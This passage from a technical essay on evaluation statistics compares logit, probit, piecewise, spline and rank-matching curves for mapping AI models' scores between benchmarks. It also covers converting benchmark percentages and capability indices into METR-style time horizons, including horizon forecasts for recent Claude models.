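| Mania and Sra, 66 models | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 0.988 | 0.998 | |
| Miller and colleagues | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
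| *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness* | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness* | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Both transformations fit better than the raw scale in every case, but these figures have the weakness described above. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* transforms the accuracies before fitting, and its collection includes several simple classifiers with low accuracy, which add a lot of variance on a stretched scale. The paper concludes that the logit gives the best fit and uses it throughout. The logit's advantage over the probit is 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.002 for CIFAR-10, which is too small to support a general preference.

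The largest residuals are better evidence against the raw line. Mania and Sra report a largest residual of 0.044, or 4.4 points, for the raw line and 0.01 for the probit line. They don't give a unit for the second figure, but it is probably one point of accuracy. If it were 0.01 on the probit scale, it would equal at most 0.4 points, which is implausibly small for the largest of 66 residuals when each model classified only 10,000 new images. If the unit is accuracy, the probit line's largest error is about three quarters smaller than the raw line's.

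Much of the raw line's error comes from a few weak models. When Mania and Sra added one bend to the raw line, at the sixth least accurate model, R-squared rose to 0.997, nearly the same as for the probit line. One straight line on the raw scale was therefore enough for the remaining 60 or so models. Miller and colleagues likewise found that the transformed scales helped most when the accuracies covered a wide range.

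They also ran something close to a held-out test, fitting logit lines to ordinary neural networks and then adding a few much weaker classifiers, such as nearest neighbours and random forests. The lines predicted the weak models fairly well on four of the new image sets, including ImageNetV2 and a set of sketches, but less well on three others, including ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. A logit line that fits strong models closely can therefore be wrong for weak ones, and checking this requires testing some weak models.

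The scale also affects how people describe the results. The curve fitted to CIFAR-10 in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness* predicts that a model that improves from 90% to 95% on the old images will improve from 79% to 88% on the new ones, a raw slope of about 1.7. The same curve has a logit slope of 0.83, which is below 1 because the improvement more than doubles the odds of a correct answer on the old images but multiplies the odds on the new ones by a smaller factor. Reporting only the logit slope could give the impression that accuracy gains shrink on the new images.

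Changing the scale doesn't help when the points don't form a narrow band. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another. Models with about 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from 50% to 95% at the new one. Logits and probits can stretch or squeeze that range, but models with the same A score will still have widely different B scores, and any curve must predict the same B score for all of them.

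### What the transformations buy for language models

For language models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos made the most direct comparison when designing BenchPress. They tested all 84 combinations of seven score transformations and twelve prediction methods on their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Besides raw, logit and probit scores, they tried the logarithm, the square root and arcsinh (a function similar to the logarithm), which compress only the high end. The seventh transformation replaced each score with the model's rank on that benchmark.

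For each test, they hid half of every model's known scores, predicted them from the rest of the table, and converted the predictions back to the original units. Repeating this with different random splits gave about 20,000 predictions per combination. They never transformed the few scores that aren't on a percentage scale, such as chess-style ratings.

The adopted method describes each model and benchmark with an average level plus two hidden factors. Its median error was 4.62 points on the logit scale, 4.62 on the probit scale and 4.66 with ranks, using the best of several smoothing constants for each. With the adopted constant, this error was 4.63 on the logit scale.

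The table below gives three comparisons that include the raw scale, so they show how much transforming the scores helps. The validation errors come from scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos set aside to choose the settings, and are higher because the method had less data to learn from. The last column shows a simpler method, closer to a plot of paired scores, that fits a separate straight line from each of several related benchmarks to the target benchmark and averages their predictions.

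| Scale | Two-factor method, median validation error | Two-factor method, median test error as a share of the true score | Separate straight lines, median test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5.20 points | 7.77% | 4.69 points |
| Probit | 5.29 points | 7.80% | 4.73 points |
| Ranks | 5.39 points | 8.00% | 4.88 points |
| Raw | 5.95 points | 8.25% | 4.96 points |
| Square root | 6.09 points | 8.95% | 4.99 points |

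Switching from raw scores to logits lowers the two-factor method's validation error by 0.75 points, or 13%, but lowers the error of separate straight lines by only about a quarter of a point. The straight lines also left about a fifth of the hidden scores unpredicted, and which scores they missed varied slightly between scales, so the smallest differences in the last column mean little.

The square root and the logarithm both do worse than no transformation, and the logarithm has a relative test error of 9.68% for the two-factor method. Both pull the high scores closer together, although scores near the ceiling need spreading out as much as those near the floor. Logits and probits evidently help because they stretch both ends of the scale, which they do in nearly the same way.

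The gap between logit and probit is smaller than the effect of incidental choices such as the smoothing constant. Changing that constant from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the logit's validation error by 0.19 points, twice the gap between the two scales. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the comparison in August 2026 on a larger table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median errors were 4.43 points for logits, 4.47 for probits and 4.61 for ranks. The order was the same as before, but the 0.04-point difference between logits and probits is too small to matter when repeated runs of one test can differ by 1 to 3 points.

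Ranks do surprisingly well for a method that ignores how far apart the scores are, but they are a poor choice for a mapping that has to handle new models. Converting a predicted rank back to a percentage relies on scores that other models have already reached, so there is no natural prediction for a model that scores higher than all of them.

This comparison probably makes the raw scale look better than it would on a plot used for forecasting, for two reasons. First, the median error does not reflect how large the worst half of the errors are, and a wrong curve would show up in the worst errors. Second, half of each test model's scores stayed in the table and were available for prediction, including scores on similar benchmarks, whereas a mapping between two tests predicts from a single score.

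A separate test comes closer to that situation. For each of 27 models, BenchPress predicted scores using only models released earlier and one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last two figures understate the error because they count the scores BenchPress was given as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and BenchPress was given ten, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 errors on scores it had to predict. The 9.20-point figure is the better guide to how accurate predictions from a single known score can be.

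That test used only the logit scale. Zeng and Papailiopoulos held out the newest 17 models on both the raw and logit scales, but used the results to choose the number of factors. No published study directly compares the two scales for predicting new language models' scores from one other test, so an analyst should run step 5 on their own data.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of evidence against constant gains in points. The study ran eight models as AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, each model with two harnesses. The tasks were sorted into ten groups by their average score across all runs. The three strongest models' lead over the other five was small on the easiest and hardest tasks and largest in the middle.

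A constant advantage in odds would produce this pattern. If the strong models' odds are always four times as high, they lead by 33 points when the others score 33%, but by only 7 points when the others score 90%. But the pattern can't show that logits are the right scale, because some of it arises simply from scores being limited to between 0% and 100%. On tasks where the eight models average 95%, the strong three can lead by at most 8 points, which happens if they score 100% and the others 92%. Any scale that stretches both ends, as logits and probits both do, would fit the pattern better than the raw scale, so the pattern gives no reason to prefer logits to probits.

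### When a raw line is good enough

Every smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. The table shows how far the best possible straight line on the raw scale is from the true curve, depending on the range of A scores the plotted models cover. It uses the earlier example, where the odds on B are four ninths of the odds on A.

| Range of scores on A | Range of scores on B | Largest error of the best raw line |
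|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 23% to 40% | 0.3 points |
| 30% to 70% | 16% to 51% | 1.4 points |
| 20% to 80% | 10% to 64% | 3.2 points |
| 10% to 90% | 5% to 80% | 5.9 points |

On a test of 200 questions, random variation alone moves a mid-range score by about 3 points. If all the models score between 30% and 70% on A, the error from using a raw line is less than half of that. Readers can also interpret the raw line's slope without a formula, no model has an infinite score, and small mistakes in the chance score or the reachable maximum have little effect.

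A raw line is safe only for models inside the range it was fitted to. For a model that scores 90% on A, the best raw line for the range from 30% to 70% predicts 67% on B, while the true curve gives 80%. New models tend to score higher on A than those already plotted, so a raw line that is accurate today can be badly off within one or two releases. An analyst who expects to reuse the mapping is better off fitting a logit line, which fits almost as well in the middle of the range, and adding a probit line to show how much the prediction depends on the shape of the tails.

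## Using piecewise and free-form curves

On raw axes, a logit line can steepen, level off or trace an S, but some relationships between two percentage scores have other shapes. In the earlier example, where half of B's questions were easy and half were hard, the curve flattened and then steepened again. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a real case in which models' accuracies on the majority and minority groups within a data set follow a precise curve, a "moon shape", instead of the straight line earlier work had found between pairs of image sets.

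For such plots, an analyst can choose a more flexible curve. The model counts below assume five to ten models per estimated parameter, a common rule of thumb in regression. The counts in the last two rows don't follow this rule and are even rougher.

| Curve | Numbers to estimate | Models needed | Prediction beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line, limits known | 2 | 10 to 20 | continues straight, then flat at the limit |
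| Line with one bend | 4, or 3 if the bend's position is known | 20 to 40, with several on each side | continues at the outer slope |
| Monotone spline | about 6 | 30 to 60 | usually flat |
| Isotonic regression | up to one per model | hundreds | flat |
| Rank matching | two whole score distributions | hundreds | none |

### The clipped line

The clipped line has a slope, an intercept and two limits. If the limits are known from the test's format and an audit, least squares can find the slope and intercept. Small changes to the slope don't affect the predictions for models on the flat parts of the line, so a search that starts from a bad guess can get stuck with most models there. Starting from an ordinary line fitted to the mid-range models avoids this.

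The flat part beyond the upper corner is right only if the limit is the highest reachable score. Clipping also handles only the rows of models along the top and bottom of a plot, not a column at the right-hand edge, where A no longer separates the models.

Clipped lines and sigmoids are hard to tell apart in practice. The clipped line that best matches a standard sigmoid is never more than about 5.6 points away from it. The two shapes were also close in the comparison mentioned earlier, in which Ho and colleagues fitted both to the same table of scores. Both fits had 253 numbers to estimate.

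| | Sigmoid | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared, cross-validated | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mean squared error, cross-validated | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC, in-sample (lower is better) | −6,490 | −6,472 |
| Mean squared error implied by the AIC, in-sample | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |

Ho and colleagues print the first three rows without saying which are in-sample. The errors in the fourth row come from the usual formula for AIC, $n\log(\text{MSE}) + 2k$, where $n$ is the number of scores and $k$ is the number of estimated parameters. They are about half the printed errors, so the printed errors and R-squared must come from the ten-fold cross-validation.

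The clipped line predicts held-out scores slightly better, while the sigmoid is slightly better on the scores used in the fit. AIC here treats all 1,324 errors as independent, but one model's errors on similar benchmarks are probably correlated, so the sigmoid's AIC advantage of 18 is weaker evidence than the strong evidence it would normally be. Both curves miss held-out scores by about 10 points (root mean squared error), which is more than the largest gap between them. The choice between them matters mainly for models near a corner of the clipped line.

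### A line with one bend

A bent line has one slope up to some score $k$ on A and another slope after it:

$$B = a + bA + d\,\max(0,\ A - k)$$

The slope is $b$ before the bend and $b + d$ after it. To fit the line, the analyst tries many values of $k$, finds $a$, $b$ and $d$ by ordinary least squares for each, and keeps the $k$ with the smallest squared error. The same formula works with logits in place of both scores.

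Beyond the data, the line continues at the slope of its outer piece, and only the models past the bend determine that slope. In the two-piece fit to ImageNetV2 mentioned earlier, only about six models determine the slope of the lower piece.

Detecting a change of slope takes far more models than measuring a single slope. Costa calculated how many models two tests must share for an 80% chance of detecting that a straight line's slope differs from 1 by 10%. MMLU and MMLU-Pro needed 23 shared models but had six. Two versions of a test that measures how long a task AI models can complete needed 31 but had seven.

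When models are spread evenly along A and the bend is at a known position in the middle, the standard error of the change in slope is four times that of a single overall slope. Detecting a change in slope therefore takes 16 times as many models as detecting an overall slope of the same size. At Costa's noise levels, a 10% change takes roughly 370 to 500 models to detect, and a 50% change takes at least 15 to 20. The analyst needs even more if they also have to search for the bend.

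### A bend with a known cause: ImageNet-A

The best-known bend in a plot of paired scores comes from ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues built this test set from labelled photographs on Flickr and other sites, keeping only those that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* plots classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on the same 200 classes of ImageNet. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among stronger classifiers, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

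The filtering explains the shape. Suppose test A is a large pool of questions, a reference model scores $A_0$ on it, and test B consists of the questions that the model got wrong. If stronger models get right everything that weaker ones do, every model below the reference scores zero on B. A model above it has solved $A - A_0$ of the pool's questions that the reference model failed, out of $1 - A_0$, so

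$$B = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

With $A_0$ at 90%, the mapping is flat at zero up to 90% on A and then gains 10 points on B for every point on A. This result holds however the questions' difficulties are distributed. It is only a guide to ImageNet-A, because those photographs came from outside ImageNet and real classifiers are only approximately ordered. Still, it gives a reason to expect a bend at ResNet-50's accuracy before looking at the scores. The paper therefore puts the break in its straight-line fit there instead of searching for a position.

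The steep part also shows how quickly a filtered test can stop being hard. The same paper gives the example of Swag, a test of everyday inference built with similar filtering. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, the new language model BERT scored 86%. An analyst fitting a curve to the earlier models would have had data from only the flat part. For any benchmark whose makers kept only the questions that a particular model failed, the natural place to look for a bend is at that model's score on A.

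### Bends that come from gaps in the data

A smooth curve can look bent when few models cover part of it. The seven models below lie exactly on the logit line from the first section, where the odds on B are four ninths of the odds on A.

| Score on A | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on B | 10.0% | 16.0% | 22.9% | 30.8% | 40.0% | 80.0% | 89.4% |

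On raw axes, the scores don't determine where a line with one bend should bend. The best fit bends at 74% on A, where its slope rises from 0.75 to 1.88, and its typical error is about 0.8 points. A line that bends at 56%, with slopes of 0.69 and 1.38, matches that error to within a hundredth of a point, and the error stays below 1 point for any bend in between. The best fit is therefore weak evidence that something changed between the five weaker models and the two stronger ones.

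The bend's position matters for predictions in the gap. For a new model that scores 75% on A, the two bent lines predict 52% and 61% on B, and the true curve gives 57%. On logit axes, the seven points form an exactly straight line. Redrawing the plot on logit axes, with the right limits, is therefore a good first test of any bend found on the raw scale. Another test is to leave out each model in turn and see how far the bend moves.

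In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) give an example of a turning point that depends heavily on the fit. Their horizontal axis is a model's release date, not a score, but the difficulty is the same. They fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, already in the past, whereas METR's own sigmoid fit had put the steepest point far in the future. When Ge and colleagues split progress into two components, each with its own sigmoid, the turning points moved to November 2024 and June 2026.

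Ge and colleagues presented the result as a sign that such forecasts are fragile, though they also argued that progress might level off soon. The later rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores does not support an early plateau.

### Monotone splines and isotonic regression

A spline joins several short polynomial pieces smoothly at points called knots. An ordinary spline can go down as well as up, which makes little sense when stronger models should do better on both tests. The I-spline avoids this by adding up building blocks that never fall:

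$$\operatorname{logit}(B) = a_0 + \sum_j w_j\, I_j(A), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Each $I_j$ rises smoothly over one part of the range of A and is flat elsewhere. No weight $w_j$ is negative, so the weighted sum never falls as A increases. The analyst chooses the knots, for instance so that equal numbers of models lie between them, and estimates the weights by least squares or binomial regression. With two knots inside the range and cubic pieces, there are five weights and a constant.

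All the building blocks are flat beyond the outermost knots. If the last knot is at the strongest model's A score, the curve predicts the same B score for every stronger model. The last piece of an ordinary cubic spline can instead rise sharply or turn downward just beyond the data.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. Whenever a model with a higher A score has a lower B score than its neighbour, the method replaces both B scores with their average, and it repeats this until no decreases remain. The five models from the R-squared example score 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% on A and 45%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 55% on B, so their fitted B scores are 42.5%, 42.5%, 50%, 57.5% and 57.5%.

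*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes applying such a fit to new scores by interpolating linearly between the fitted values and using the nearest end value outside the range. With this method, the prediction for a model that scores 80% on A is 57.5%, compared with 74% from a straight line fitted to the raw scores.

Isotonic regression works better when there are many points and both scales are short. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted it using 330 expert scores, to convert marks from three AI judges into the marks that a panel of medical experts would give. The AI judges were stricter than the panel, so the fit raised their marks. Because the highest possible mark was still 5, the raised marks fell within a narrower range, which makes good and very good diagnoses harder to tell apart.

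Zhang and colleagues tested whether an I-spline predicts later models better than a sigmoid. Their horizontal axis is training compute, so the result is evidence about flexibility in general, not about a mapping between two evaluations. They used thousands of models on six benchmarks to fit curves meant to lie above 98% of models at each level of compute. They then checked each curve against models from the next period. The results below are averages over three pairs of periods.

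| Curve | Loss, same period (×10⁻³) | Loss, next period (×10⁻³) | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.60% |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.81% |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.41% |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.21% |

The loss penalises models above the curve much more heavily than models below it. Calibration error is the gap between the share of models under the curve and the intended 98%. The spline's loss was 2% lower than the sigmoid's in the period used for fitting but only 0.2% lower in the next period, and its calibration error was slightly higher. The spline's extra flexibility therefore made almost no difference, even with far more models than most pairs of benchmarks have in common.

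The test was also easy for the spline. Zhang and colleagues checked later models only at levels of compute that the earlier ones had covered, so they never used the spline to predict beyond its last knot.

### Matching ranks instead of scores

Equipercentile linking, or rank matching, comes from school testing, where it translates scores between exams such as the American college admissions tests SAT and ACT. A score on A corresponds to the score on B that has the same share of test-takers below it. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the shares scoring below a given mark, the mapping is

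$$B = G_B^{-1}\bigl(G_A(A)\bigr)$$

The analyst sorts the AI models' A scores and B scores separately, then pairs the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. This method needs no assumption about the curve's shape except that it rises. The two tests can be given to different models, as long as the two groups are equally able. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) uses background information about the test-takers to handle groups that differ in ability.

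However, rank matching doesn't predict a model's score. In the five-model example, the sorted scores on both tests are 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, so rank matching maps every score to itself, including 60% on A to 60% on B. A least-squares line has a slope of 0.8 and predicts 58% for the model that scored 60% on A, because a model that scores highest on one test usually does slightly worse on the other. Rank matching ignores which model got which score, so it would give the same mapping even if the strongest models on A were the weakest on B. It suits a conversion table that has to work the same way in both directions. A regression curve is better for estimating a missing score or judging whether a model's residual is suspicious.

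It also needs many models. If B scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimated 90th percentile has a standard error of about 5 points with 25 models and 0.8 points with 1,000. Some of this error cancels out if the same models are scored on both tests. Like the rank transformation, the method has no natural way to handle a model that scores higher than all earlier ones.

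Collections of open models can supply such numbers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calibrated each of five question sets with 3,467 to 4,680 models, using the models as common test-takers to link separate parts of a benchmark. But many benchmark pairs in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table of frontier models share only 5 to 12 models, so the straight-line method they tested averages separate fits instead of estimating one larger regression.

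*Balance of Benchmarks* applies the idea of equating, borrowed from school tests, to 148 benchmarks with about 36 scores each on average. It gives each benchmark a normal curve with only two numbers to estimate, a compromise between straight lines and free-form curves. The curvature made little difference to how well the method ranked models on held-out benchmarks. In the larger of two comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.799 for the curves with equal weighting and 0.815 for a version with straight lines, a difference that could be due to chance. Rank correlations are a poor measure of the size of errors in points, so this isn't a full test of the curves.

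### When extra freedom pays

A more flexible curve clearly helps when there are enough precise points across the whole range. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared a straight logit line with a six-parameter cubic spline, using success rates on individual problems instead of whole benchmark scores. The more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so the comparison depended on how much chance alone could improve the fit.

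The study simulated data from the fitted straight line 200 times, then fitted both the line and the more flexible curve to each simulated data set. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the more flexible curve exceeded about 10 in only 5% of the simulations. In the real data it was 404 in one comparison and 5,642 in another, so the straight line was clearly the wrong shape.

Anyone who suspects a bend in a plot of paired scores can use the same test. They simulate B scores from the best-fitting logit line, with the same scatter as the real data, and search for the best bend in each simulated plot. If the real bend improves the fit no more than most of the simulated ones do, it is probably noise. Standard significance tests that treat the bend's position as known are too lenient, because the search has picked the position that most improves the fit.

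With a dozen shared models, a logit line with the right limits is usually a better choice than a piecewise or free-form curve, even if its residuals show a slight wave. A bend is reasonable with that few models if the test's construction fixes the bend's position in advance, as in ImageNet-A, and there are models on both sides of it. With several dozen models or more, a monotone spline is worth trying for predictions inside the range, but it should beat the logit line on held-out models by more than the noise in that comparison. For models stronger than any on the plot, the spline's flat end is a poor default, and the analyst should report the logit line's prediction alongside the spline's.

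## Mapping a percentage to a score with no upper limit

The curves so far have related one percentage to another. Many models also have other kinds of scores, such as a rating from head-to-head contests, a position on a capability index, a loss (error in predicting text) or a time horizon (the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability). None of these stops at 100%. As models improve, the percentage flattens near its limit while the other score keeps changing, so a plot of the two raw scores bends even if the models haven't changed qualitatively.

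The analyst therefore has to choose a scale for each axis separately.

| Score | Limits | Usual scale |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | chance score and reachable maximum | logit or probit of the rescaled score |
| Time horizon | above zero, no maximum | logarithm |
| Rating or capability index | none | unchanged |
| Loss | a minimum, no maximum | unchanged |

To predict an unbounded score from a percentage, the analyst fits a straight line relating the score to the logit of the percentage. To predict the percentage from the unbounded score, they fit the sigmoid from the first section, which bounds the percentage but not the score.

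### Why log horizon goes with the logit

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a fitted logistic curve gives a model an even chance of success. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model runs. If a model has horizon $h$ and a task takes a person time $t$, the curve is

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

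The slope $\beta$ is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. On a benchmark whose tasks all take a person the same time $t$, the expected score $A$ equals $P$, so

$$\operatorname{logit}(A) = \beta \log_2 h - \beta \log_2 t$$

This is a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon. The table shows it for one-hour tasks and a slope of 0.6.

| Horizon | Logit of score | Score |
|---|---|---|
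| 15 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1.2 | 77% |
| 16 hours | 2.4 | 92% |
| 64 hours | 3.6 | 97% |

Each row has four times the horizon of the row above and a logit 1.2 higher, but the percentage gains shrink from 27 points to less than 6. A line drawn through the first three models on a plot of raw percentage against log horizon would predict 104% for the fourth.

Real benchmarks mix short and long tasks, which makes the line shallower. If task lengths follow a bell curve on the log scale with a standard deviation of two doublings, the slope in the middle falls from 0.6 to about 0.49. A wider spread of difficulty makes any link function shallower for the same reason. The line also bends slightly, but the bend would be hard to see over most of the range.

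Using the line in reverse is risky near the ceiling. On the one-hour tasks, a score of 95% implies a horizon of 30 hours, 98% implies 90 hours and 99% implies about 200. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, making the reachable maximum 97%, a score of 95% implies 87 hours instead of 30. An error in the reachable maximum can therefore triple the estimated horizon, even if it would cause only a minor problem in a mapping between two percentages.

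### METR's conversion of benchmark percentages

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) used this relationship to estimate horizons on benchmarks METR hadn't run itself. It covers nine benchmarks, from mathematics contests to computer use, that had public scores and some estimate of how long each task takes a person. For multiple-choice tests, METR raised the curve's lower limit to the score expected from random guessing.

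Where scores were available for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR estimated both $h$ and $\beta$ by maximum likelihood. When only an overall percentage was available, METR couldn't estimate both, so it fixed $\beta$ at 0.6, roughly the average $\beta$ on its own software tasks. It then searched for the horizon $h$ at which the predicted average score over all the tasks matched the model's actual score.

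On METR's tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of 2 of the original ones, and usually within 25%. This is the most favourable test, because the assumed slope came from those tasks. On other benchmarks, the error depends on how far the score is from 50%. The table gives the horizon as a multiple of task length, assuming that all tasks are equally long and the score has been corrected for guessing.

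| Corrected score | True slope 0.3 | Assumed slope 0.6 | True slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/25 | 1/5 | 1/2.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 25 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 900 | 30 | 5.5 |

A wrong slope also changes the apparent rate of progress. Suppose the best score rises from 50% to 95% in a year and the true slope is 1.2. The horizon doubled about every five months, but an analyst who assumes a slope of 0.6 will report a doubling about every two and a half months.

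METR found this error when it applied the shortcut to benchmarks where it had better data. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, the true slope is much higher than 0.6. Because o4-mini had a high overall score, the shortcut gave it a much longer horizon than earlier models, although its true horizon was only somewhat longer. This made the trend too steep.

METR reports that on GPQA Diamond, strong models have a slope below 0.6 and the shortcut again made the trend steeper, yet it describes LiveCodeBench as the opposite case. The statement about GPQA is probably a slip. If the true slope is below 0.6, a high score implies a longer horizon than the shortcut gives, so the shortcut should flatten the trend, unless the difference between the sets of scores used for the two GPQA trends outweighed this effect.

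The low slope for strong models on GPQA could come from errors in the answer key. A model that knows nearly everything fails mostly on faulty questions, which aren't necessarily the long ones. METR lists label noise as one possible reason for o3-mini's low slope and long horizon, and suggests an item-level analysis to check.

Some benchmarks don't support a time horizon, and the plain percentage is more informative for them. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall to 50% only beyond 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test. Video length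 also differs from the time a person needs to answer, because a viewer can skip through the video.

### Task length isn't quite difficulty

The derivation assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in log time with a monotone spline $f$ that all the models share:

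$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$. The fitted spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The spline predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all twelve measures, although much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Using one slope for all models also did better on eleven of the twelve than fitting a separate slope to each. Horizons calculated from separate slopes are therefore likely to have some extra scatter.

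If the spline is right, a plot of log horizon against a benchmark's logit should rise steeply between 2 and 30 minutes, because models need little extra ability to cross that range, but this bend can be missing. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from a fuller version of their spline model, they nearly matched the log horizons from the ordinary straight-line method. Those horizons therefore behave like a general measure of ability expressed in minutes. This helps explain why they fall close to a straight line when plotted against a capability index, and it makes the straightness weak evidence about human time.

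### From a capability index to a horizon

Ho and colleagues fitted such a line in December 2025, using the capability scale from their equation for benchmark scores. They took the models that METR had measured, chose about 60% of them at random to fit a straight line from capability $C$ to log horizon, and tested it on the rest. R-squared was 0.85, and the line was

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The horizon appears to be in minutes. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 at its high reasoning setting gives a horizon of 181, and METR's horizon for GPT-5 is 137 minutes.

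An R-squared of 0.85 still allows large errors in hours. The typical residual is then about 39% of the standard deviation of the log horizons. If the natural logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical residual is 0.58, and about a third of predictions would be too high or too low by a factor of 1.8 or more.

Single benchmarks mostly did worse than the index. The logit of GPQA Diamond gave an R-squared of 0.75. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, and the median R-squared over the other 18 was 0.62. R-squared was negative for SWE-Bench Verified (a test of fixing software bugs) and LiveBench (a mixed set of tasks), meaning the line predicted the test models' horizons worse than their average horizon would have.

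FrontierMath reached 0.97, but Ho and colleagues give this result little weight because only about ten models had both scores. With the same split, six of those models would be used to fit the line and four to test it. If the true squared correlation were 0.85, a random sample of four models would show 0.97 or more about one time in five. FrontierMath was also picked out of 18 benchmarks for its high value. Five others also scored higher than the index, and none of the six had more than 13 models, about half as many as the index had.

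Because the curve is exponential, small differences in capability produce large differences in horizon. The best models gain 0.55 units a year, which multiplies their horizons by $e^{3.69 \times 0.55} \approx 7.6$, a doubling every 4.1 months. The confidence interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to factors from 5.3 to 11.8, ignoring any uncertainty in the 3.69.

Ho and colleagues also extrapolate to a capability score of around 4.4 in October 2028 and match it to a horizon of 17 weeks. The printed formula gives 11 weeks of continuous time for 4.4 and 17 weeks for 4.5, so rounding the score to one decimal place can change the answer by half.

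Epoch AI's index has no maximum, like a chess rating. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues' formula gives a similar figure, about 4.5 points. In their units, a doubling takes 0.188, and the 20 points between the two reference models correspond to 0.84.

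### Predicting horizons before METR measured them

In 2026 Anthropic began publishing its own version of the index, which also includes internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the values off Anthropic's plot and fitted a straight line relating them to the log horizons of models METR had already measured. For the 50% horizon, R-squared was above 0.99.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used much the same method with a different set of capability scores and 14 reasoning models, with an R-squared of 0.977. Both lines fitted past models almost perfectly, but their estimates for Claude Mythos Preview differed by a factor of 2.5.

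| Source of the prediction | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Anthropic's index | Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Donahue | Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | |

METR published its result for an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026. The 50% horizon was above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable, so it doesn't show which prediction was more accurate. The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, well below the predicted 5.5 hours.

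*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* suggests that the shortfall came from a difference between model versions. METR had tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic's index value was for the version launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two on some cybersecurity tests. We therefore can't tell from the miss whether the line was right. METR's horizon page lists Opus 4.7 among the models without a measurement, so the prediction for that model is also untested.

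The same post shows how much a prediction can shift when only the index changes. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25, and all the values on its plot shifted slightly. Refitting the line lowered the prediction for Mythos Preview from 40.3 to 33.8 hours and for Opus 4.7 from 18.8 to 15.4 hours, although there was no new information about either model's horizon. The prediction for Opus 4.8 was 20.0 hours.

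### The ceiling on an unlimited scale

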